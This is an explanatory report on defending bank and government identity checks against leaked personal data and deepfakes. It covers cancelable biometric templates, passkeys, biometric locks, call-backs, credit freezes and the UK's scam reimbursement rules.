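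An issuer can reduce the problem by giving Marta's phone a batch of credentials, each with a different key, so that she uses each one once. The shops then can't tell that she is the same customer by comparing records. The issuer still could with their help, because it signed every credential. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can prevent even that by letting a phone prove that it holds a valid signature without showing which one. The protected hardware in most phones doesn't yet support the signatures best suited to this, which makes such proofs slower and more complicated.

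Status checks can also reveal Marta's movements. If the bank asks the issuer about her credential every time she uses it, the issuer gets a record of where she has been. The bank can avoid this by downloading the whole status list, but a credential's position in the list is another number that shops could use to identify her, unless each credential in the batch has its own position.

Whoever can revoke a credential can shut somebody out, and better cryptography doesn't solve that. Revocation works well in Estonia because nearly every service rejects a revoked credential. So if an official withdraws Marta's credential by mistake, or a government does it to punish her, she loses access to her bank, her prescriptions and her tax account all at once. The law's main safeguard is that people don't have to use the wallet. RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application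 (EUDI Wallet)* confirms this and says that Estonians can keep using their identity cards and Mobile-ID.

A formal right to refuse may be of little use once everybody else has accepted. RIA's review of the 2017 crisis noted that, for most of the nearly 5,000 services that relied on the identity card, going to an office and signing by hand was no longer an acceptable alternative. It therefore recommended building other electronic means of access. These would also protect people from wrongful revocation, provided that different bodies control them, but they would give impostors more ways in.

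### Biometric templates

The wallet and the identity card can both get new keys. For faces and fingers, engineers have tried to replace the stored template. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets three requirements:

- A protected template must be irreversible, meaning that nobody can rebuild the face or finger from it.
- It must be unlinkable, so that nobody can tell whether templates in two databases belong to the same person.
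- It must be renewable, so that the operator can cancel it and make a different one from the same face.

A cancelable template tries to meet them by scrambling the face data with a key. One well-known approach works like this:

1. The software turns Marta's picture into a list of numbers, *x*.
2. The bank picks a random key, which generates 512 random lists of the same length, *r*₁ to *r*₅₁₂.
3. For each *r*ᵢ, the software records 1 if *x* · *r*ᵢ is positive and 0 if it isn't. The bank stores these 512 bits, keeps the key somewhere else, and deletes *x* and the picture.
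4. When Marta logs in, the software makes 512 bits from her new picture with the same key and counts how many differ from the stored ones. It accepts her if the count is low enough.
5. If the bits leak, the bank deletes them, picks a new key and makes a new template from a fresh picture.

The count depends on how similar the two pictures are. If *θ* is the angle between the two lists of numbers, each bit differs with probability *θ*/180°. Suppose, with invented figures, that two pictures of Marta are 40° apart, while pictures of Marta and a stranger are 90° apart. Marta's bits will differ in about 114 places out of 512 and the stranger's in about 256, so a cut-off of 180 easily separates them. Two templates that the bank makes from Marta's face with different keys will differ in about half their bits, just as two strangers' would, so the stolen bits won't match the new template and nobody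 can link the two by comparing them.

The protection is much weaker if the key leaks along with the bits. Each bit then shows which side of a known boundary *x* is on, and 512 bits narrow down the direction of *x* enough to construct a list that would match. In 2006 Kong and colleagues examined a scheme of this type whose inventors had reported almost perfect accuracy, and found that this accuracy depended on assuming that an impostor never had the customer's key. With a stolen key, the scheme was at best as accurate as the ordinary face or fingerprint matching underneath it.

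### Rebuilding a face from its template

Researchers have shown that images can be recovered from ordinary, unprotected biometric templates, although suppliers used to assure customers that a template was only a string of numbers and that this was impossible. In 2007 Cappelli and colleagues reconstructed fingerprint images from templates in a standard format, which record little more than the points where ridges end or split. They concluded that the images had a high chance of deceiving commercial matching software, but that a human expert would probably notice something wrong.

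In 2018, Mai and colleagues trained a neural network to turn face templates back into pictures. They needed to be able to run the template software on photographs of their choice, but didn't need to know how it worked. At a match threshold that accepted one stranger in 1,000, about 95 per cent of the rebuilt faces matched the photograph the template came from, and about 58 per cent matched a different photograph of the same person. The second figure is the better guide to fraud, because a criminal's rebuilt face would usually be compared with a picture taken on another day. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so an unprotected template should probably be handled as carefully as a photograph of the person's face.

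A bank that stores cancelable biometric templates and keeps the keys separately protects its customers if someone later steals its database. The method resembles the usual advice to store scrambled passwords, and the bank has to adopt it before the leak.

Renewing a template doesn't help once the photograph itself has leaked. Suppose a criminal has Marta's official portrait, and the bank responds by giving her a new key and a new template. The criminal animates the portrait and feeds the video to the bank's software. The software turns the face into a list of numbers close to Marta's and scrambles it with her new key, as it does for anyone claiming to be Marta. The number of differing bits depends only on the angle *θ* between the two faces, which the new key doesn't change, so the video matches the new template as well as it would have matched the old one. Her face is the old item in the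 definition, and it still works.

Template renewal would therefore not have helped the millions of Salvadorans whose portraits leaked, and neither would any other change to how a bank stores faces. Keeping the scrambling key on Marta's phone instead of the bank's computer would stop the criminal, who doesn't have the phone. But then the phone provides the protection, and an ordinary cryptographic key on it would protect her just as well with less trouble. Passkeys, which websites increasingly use in place of passwords, work that way.

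### Biometric locks

When a person can't replace a face, the next best option may be to stop a system from accepting it. India lets people lock their biometrics in the Aadhaar system. While the lock is on, UIDAI refuses any request to confirm the holder's identity by fingerprint, iris or face, however good the match. The holder can unlock them briefly when needed. The holder can also lock the Aadhaar number separately and use a virtual ID to unlock it.

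In June 2026 a cybercrime unit of India's Home Ministry recommended the biometric lock in an advisory on deepfakes, IANS reported. It called locking "the strongest defence against this type of remote identity theft", in which criminals record a person's face during a deceptive video call and animate it to commit fraud. The claim is reasonable for checks that go through UIDAI, because even a perfect deepfake fails against a locked profile, while no detector can guarantee the same protection.

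The lock is less effective against the other frauds the same advisory lists, which involve account recovery and video calls in which a bank employee checks the customer. When a bank compares a video with the picture on a card, or an employee looks at the caller, the check may never reach UIDAI, in which case the lock can't stop the fraud. The advisory also asks companies to build deepfake detection into their own systems, which they would hardly need if the lock were enough.

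Locking also shifts risk to the registered phone number, because the holder normally unlocks the biometrics with a code that UIDAI sends there. Someone who takes over the number might be able to unlock the biometrics and then use the deepfake. The Home Ministry's unit warns people to treat a sudden loss of mobile service as a possible sign of this kind of attack.

A lock is more like the suspension of the Estonian cards than like revocation. Unlocking makes the leaked face usable again, so the holder is protected only while the lock is on. The United States has a cruder version for Social Security numbers. AARP describes a block that people can put on their number, which stops everyone, including them, from accessing their record through the Social Security Administration's phone and online services. The block does not stop a lender from accepting the number as proof of identity.

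The lock would probably help most against fingerprint fraud. Many Indians withdraw cash from a local agent by giving their Aadhaar number and pressing a finger on a scanner. In 2022 and 2023, police in several Indian states investigated gangs that had copied fingerprints from property deeds on government websites and used them to empty bank accounts. A lock would have stopped those withdrawals. But the people who depend on these agents often have no bank branch nearby. They would have to unlock their fingerprints every time they needed cash, and some have no phone of their own.

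## Designing checks that assume the data is public

An Aadhaar lock protects only the people who switch it on, but a bank can protect all its customers by changing what it accepts as proof of identity. Each step in its checks should stop someone who knows everything in the register and can generate any image or voice.

Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. The bank likewise assumes that a fraudster already has Marta Novak's identity number, address, portrait and voice. It can still rely on the key on her phone, the chip in her passport, a phone number or address it confirmed earlier, and her presence in a branch.

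A step here means a whole stage, such as opening an account, which may include several checks. The bank can still look Marta up by her number and film her face, as long as an impostor who passes both checks still can't get in. The rule doesn't cover a thief who takes her unlocked phone or an employee who takes bribes. It also doesn't stop a fraudster from persuading Marta to send money herself, so large payments need other measures.

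### Five steps at Marta's bank

| Step | Checks that fail | Who can pass them | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Photo of a card, film of a face, register lookup | Anyone with a leaked record and a good generator | A passport chip that answers the bank's random number, a signed digital credential, or a code sent by post |
| Logging in | Password and texted code | Anyone who gets Marta to type both into a fake site | A passkey |
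| Phoning support | Identity number, birth date, sound of her voice | Anyone with a leaked record and a few seconds of her speech | Approval in the bank's app, or a call back to the number on file |
| Making a large payment | Being logged in | A fraudster who has deceived Marta | A delay, a call back, or a second person's approval |
| Recovering the account | A new film of her face | Anyone who can animate her portrait | A spare passkey, a recovery code, a waiting period with notices, or a branch visit |

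To open an account, Marta would hold her passport against her phone so its chip could respond to a random number sent by the bank. A thief with the Danish or Salvadoran data couldn't produce that response. The bank would still compare her face with the signed portrait on the chip, in case someone had stolen the passport. A thief might pass that comparison with a deepfake, but would need to steal a passport for every account.

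NIST also accepts proof that the applicant controls an existing digital account, such as one at another bank. This is convenient, but only as reliable as the other bank's checks.

When Marta phones support, the employee can send her app a request, which she approves with her key. The same channel can protect her from impostors who claim to be the bank. Monzo, a British bank, shows in its app whether one of its staff is on the phone with the customer.

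### How a passkey works

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that works for one website. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, comes from the body that sets technical standards for the web. Its third version became final on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Registration and login work like this:

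1. Marta's phone creates a new pair of keys for her bank's site. It keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one.
2. When she wants to log in, the bank sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. Her browser puts the challenge into a message with the address of the site it is connected to. Marta doesn't type the address, so a convincing web page can't trick her into entering the wrong one.
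4. The phone looks for a key that belongs to that address. If it has one, it asks for her fingerprint or PIN and signs the message.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the message contains its own address and the challenge it has just sent.

ImperialViolet, a technical blog, explains why the signed message needs both the site's address and the challenge. The address stops a fake site from asking for a signature and using it at the real bank, and the challenge stops anyone who gets hold of a signature for the real site from using it to sign in again.

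A thief can't use a population register to calculate Marta's signature, because her private key is random and unrelated to her name, number or birthday. A deepfake doesn't help either, because her face or fingerprint only unlocks the key on her own phone. A caller with a perfect copy of her mother's voice can talk her into reading out a texted code, but not her private key, because she has no way to see it.

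Texted codes are a weakness. Neopay describes British banks' reports that criminals trick customers into giving up one-time codes, then use them to register digital wallets and spend the customers' money. In a Google study published in 2019, texted codes stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks but only 76 per cent of targeted ones. Security keys are hardware devices that use the same kind of signature as passkeys, and no user in the study who relied only on them fell victim to targeted phishing. In 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers couldn't log in because Cloudflare required hardware keys.

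A bank loses much of this protection if it keeps the older methods as alternatives, because an impostor can log in with a password and a texted code instead. NIST requires services at the middle level of its login security standard to offer an option that resists phishing, but customers don't have to use it.

A thief can also exploit passkey registration. In an example from W3C (2025), a user signs in with an existing method, possibly a password, and then creates a passkey. A thief with the password could sign in and register his own phone. The bank should therefore ask for stronger proof of identity before it accepts a first passkey, and notify the customer when one is added, using contact details it already has.

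Most phones also copy passkeys to the owner's other devices through an Apple, Google or similar account. This keeps owners from being locked out if they lose or break their phone, but a thief who takes over the account may be able to get the passkeys too.

### Support desks and account recovery

An impostor will use whichever way into an account is easiest. If, hypothetically, one attempt in a million gets past the passkey and one in fifty gets through account recovery, the passkey adds almost no protection against a criminal who knows about the recovery route. Attacks on existing accounts are common. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the first six months of a year, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the rise. The total doesn't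 show how many takeovers began with a recovery request.

The best-documented support desk failure involves employees' accounts. In August 2023, a hacker posing as an employee phoned the help desk that the outsourcing company Cognizant ran for Clorox, the American bleach maker, and said he couldn't log in. Clorox sued Cognizant in 2025, and its complaint includes call transcripts in which the agent gives out a new password without checking who is calling. Clorox says agents also reset the employee's multi-factor login, and it puts the damage from the attack at $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for limited help desk work and had poor security of its own.

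According to the complaint, agents were supposed to send callers to a self-service tool or, failing that, check their user name and their manager's name. Checking these names would have failed the design rule even if the agent had done it, because colleagues' names are often on LinkedIn. The hacker did not need a leaked register or a cloned voice, but both would be useful to him at a help desk that asks for an identity number and listens for a familiar voice.

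Criminals also pose as the help desk. *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) summarises Google's analysis of a group that phones employees on their personal mobiles, says a security upgrade is due and sends them to a fake login page. The caller ID can match the real help desk's number. Google traced about $10.7 million in bitcoin to 18 addresses linked to the group between January and May 2026. Training doesn't reliably stop employees from being fooled, and passkeys are harder to give away than passwords. *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an employee of a security company gave an impostor a password.

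Evidence about bank customers is weaker. A reader commenting on the KrebsOnSecurity article about Nexus wrote that criminals got into his Chase account despite its two-factor login, because the bank had removed that protection after someone verified their identity with his actual driving licence. The story is unconfirmed, but a bank that accepts a scan of a licence for account recovery should expect cases like it.

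Some services avoid the problem by refusing to restore access to locked-out users. IDPro, a professional body for people who work on digital identity, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the second factor and the backup codes loses the account for good. A bank can't permanently lock customers out of their savings.

The bank can, however, make recovery depend on things Marta set up earlier. She could register a second passkey on a tablet or a cheap hardware key when she opens the account, and keep a recovery code at home. If she has lost all of these, she could visit a branch with her passport. If she can't travel, the bank could start a waiting period and send notices to every address it has for her.

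Suppose the bank makes her wait three days and sends a text, an email and a message to her other device. If the real Marta has an 80 per cent chance of seeing each of them in time, she would miss all three about once in 125 cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The true figure would be higher, since someone in hospital may miss everything and a criminal may have taken over her phone number. The wait also inconveniences customers, who would spend a combined 150,000 days a year without full access if 50,000 of them had to wait. The bank can reduce the disruption by letting their cards work for small purchases during the wait.

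Fraudsters can also strike when a customer adds a new phone or key. A service may send a code for linking the device, and a fraudster can persuade the customer to pass it on or type it into a fake site. NIST considers a QR code more robust when it comes from a trusted source, such as a session where the customer has already logged in, because the QR code normally contains the service's own address.

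### Call-backs, delays and limits

In a call-back, the employee hangs up and rings a number from the organisation's own records, so nobody has to judge whether a voice or face is real. At Arup, contacting head office exposed the fraud, so doing it before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. The chairman of Fideuram could have rung Intesa's chief executive before acting on the WhatsApp message.

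Call-backs fail if the fraudster has taken over the number on file. A bank should not call a number that was changed recently, and should check whether the phone company has recently moved the number to a new SIM card. Fraudsters also tell their targets that a deal is secret, as they did at Fideuram and Arup, which makes a call-back seem like a breach of confidence. A company can avoid this problem by requiring a call-back for every payment above a certain size, so that employees can make one without accusing a chief executive of being an impostor.

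Delays give the customer time to change their mind and the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Limits cap the loss. A bank might set a low daily limit for new payees and delay any increase until the next day, so a fraudster can't get the limit raised and take the money in the same phone call.

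Evidence for any one of these measures is hard to find because banks introduce several together. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes one payment firm that introduced holds on riskier payments along with new detection software, warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm said its losses were about 50 per cent lower than it had forecast. This is encouraging, but the forecast was the firm's own, and the effect of the holds can't be separated from that of the other measures.

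Most of the payments a bank delays will be legitimate. Frontier Economics found that scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent over Britain's main instant payment system. Suppose a bank holds the riskiest 1 per cent of payments by value, or £10,000 in every million, and this catches 60 per cent of the scams. The bank would stop about £70 of fraud and delay about £9,930 of legitimate payments, including some house deposits.

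### Freezing credit by default

A credit freeze stops a credit bureau from showing a person's file to new lenders. Most lenders won't lend without seeing the file, so they would still turn down an impostor with Marta's details, a perfect forged card and a convincing deepfake. Americans have been able to freeze and unfreeze their files for free since 2018, but they have to do it separately at each of the three main bureaus, and a parent has to ask on a child's behalf.

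The simplest improvement would be to freeze everybody's credit file by default. People would unfreeze their file for a day or two when they wanted to borrow. This would protect people who never hear about a leak, and it would help children most, since their files can stay frozen for years without inconvenience. Lenders would lose some impulsive customers, and credit bureaus would lose some of the money they earn by selling access to files.

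If credit files were frozen by default, fraudsters would target the unfreezing step. In 2017 Brian Krebs reported that the credit bureau Experian would send the PIN for unfreezing a file to anyone who supplied the person's name, address, birth date and Social Security number and answered some questions about personal facts. A default freeze would need to require a passkey or an in-person check for unfreezing. It also wouldn't stop fraud that involves no credit file, such as a false tax return or a takeover of an existing account.

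Denmark has a weaker safeguard, a credit warning that Danes can add to their entry in the CPR register. Lenders are asked to take extra care, but they can still lend.

### Keeping the result and deleting the scan

A bank that has checked Marta's passport must be able to show later that it did. It could record the type of document, its number, the date, the checks it ran and their results, and then delete the pictures. Federal rules on identifying customers already allow American banks to do this, since they require a description of the document but not a copy. European money-laundering rules require copies, so the law would have to change before a European bank could do the same. NIST requires identity services to have a policy for keeping and deleting personal data and to assess the privacy risks of their schedule, but lets them decide how long to keep the data.

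In the earlier example of twenty companies holding a scan of Marta's card, deleting it after 30 days instead of five years would cut the chance of at least one leak from about 63 per cent to less than 2 per cent. An intruder who stayed in a company's systems for months, as at IDScan.net, could still copy each scan as it arrived, but wouldn't find years of old ones.

This has drawbacks for the bank. If Marta later says that an impostor opened the account, investigators can't look at the picture. The bank also can't run an improved forgery detector over last year's applications, or compare her face with the original film when she loses her phone. Keeping the images for a short period preserves most of the first two uses, because many frauds come to light when the first repayments fail. The bank shouldn't rely on a face check for account recovery anyway.

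### Who pays when a check fails

Banks decide how carefully to check, so it matters whether they pay for mistakes. In Britain, customers have long been entitled to refunds when someone takes money without their permission, but until recently they had much weaker rights if a fraudster persuaded them to make the transfer themselves (authorised push payment fraud).

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Fraudsters need an account to receive the money, so a bank that lets an impostor open one with a leaked identity now shares the cost of reimbursing victims.

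In an evaluation commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, Frontier Economics estimated that the value of scams was on average 21 per cent lower in the policy's first year than before it, a fall of about £73 million a year. Firms' costs rose by £44 million to £56 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent.

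This pattern fits the idea that liability changes behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because firms with unusually high rates in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, whatever the rules. The interviews are more informative. One firm that had not joined the earlier voluntary refund scheme called the requirement "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls, while others said they would have done much of the work anyway.

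The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and says it can't be definitive about the size of the effect. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, by contrast, attributes the whole fall to the policy.

More recent figures suggest the fall may not have lasted. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), authorised fraud rose by 22 per cent from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while unauthorised fraud fell by 2 per cent. These figures come from the trade body UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, sometimes long after the payment. Frontier Economics used this delay to explain a rise in 2025, pointing to investment scams that take victims up to 18 months on average to report. The delay probably doesn't explain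 most of the 2026 rise, because the number of cases rose by 25 per cent and about 69 per cent of them were purchase scams, which people usually notice when the goods don't arrive.

Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing before the rule. The consumer group Which? has also criticised the rule for excluding transfers between accounts at the same bank.

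UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that reimbursement helps victims but isn't stopping fraud, and that social media companies should face tougher duties. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost of reimbursement, but the argument is reasonable, since 58 per cent of authorised fraud cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms. The organisation that leaked a victim's details doesn't pay a share either, and making it pay would be hard because a victim can rarely prove where the fraudster got the details.

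There is little sign so far that refunds make customers less careful, which is a common objection to them. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3 per cent of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. However, some firms told Frontier Economics that this ground for refusal was hard to use. In a survey, only 24 per cent of consumers knew the policy existed, so most could not have become careless because of it.

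Under a framework that took effect in Singapore in December 2024, a bank must cover a customer's loss from certain phishing scams if it neglected a listed duty, such as blocking high-risk actions for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token. The list gives banks a clearer target than the British rule does, but a bank that has met every duty has less reason to do more.

### People the new checks turn away

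The replacement checks work best for people with a recent phone, a passport with a chip and a branch nearby. Someone who shares a phone, has just left a violent partner and doesn't have her documents, or has an expired passport may fail all of them. A delay that only annoys Marta could make another customer lose a flat. Hanging up and calling back is harder for people who find phone calls difficult, and Public Sector Counter Fraud Journal (2025) includes an article on conflicts between fraud controls and customers who stammer.

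NIST says services should offer several ways to prove identity and let trained staff, called trusted referees, decide cases that don't fit, such as an applicant whose documents show an old surname. Someone who knows the applicant can also vouch for them, which may help a homeless person. Services must give people a way to contest a refusal after a fraud check. These provisions are sensible, but impostors can use them too, and a good deepfake could fool a referee who relies on sympathy and a video call. NIST therefore requires the different methods to give comparable assurance overall and services to have controls against staff who collude with applicants.

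A bank can reduce the conflict by arranging the exception in advance. A customer without a smartphone could get a hardware key and a printed recovery code during a single branch or home visit. Nobody could then get into her account merely by saying that she has no phone. She still needs that visit, and branch closures make it harder to arrange.

In-person checks are slow and can be fooled, but an impostor has to appear for each one and risk arrest. IDPro similarly argues that attacks in the physical world are much harder to carry out at scale. A bank can reserve in-person checks for rare events, such as a lost phone with no spare key, so that most customers never need one.

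### Where liveness detection still fits

Liveness detection fails the design rule, which assumes an attacker who can generate any video, but there is still a good case for keeping it. Most attackers are less capable than the rule assumes, and the best systems stopped nearly all the photos, screens and masks in the US government's tests. Liveness detection also makes each attempt more work, which matters most against a criminal with a list of millions of names. It works for people who have no chip or key, and it takes an honest applicant a few seconds.

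A bank that relies on a check to detect fakes may not notice if newer ones start getting through, and may also remove other checks to make the application quicker.

The bank can resolve this by sending applicants who fail to a stronger check, such as a code by post, and by not treating a pass as enough on its own to open an account, move a large sum or register a new phone. To test whether it relies too much on the software, the bank can consider a month in which the software accepted everybody. If impostors with a leaked register could then open or take over accounts, the bank needs another check.
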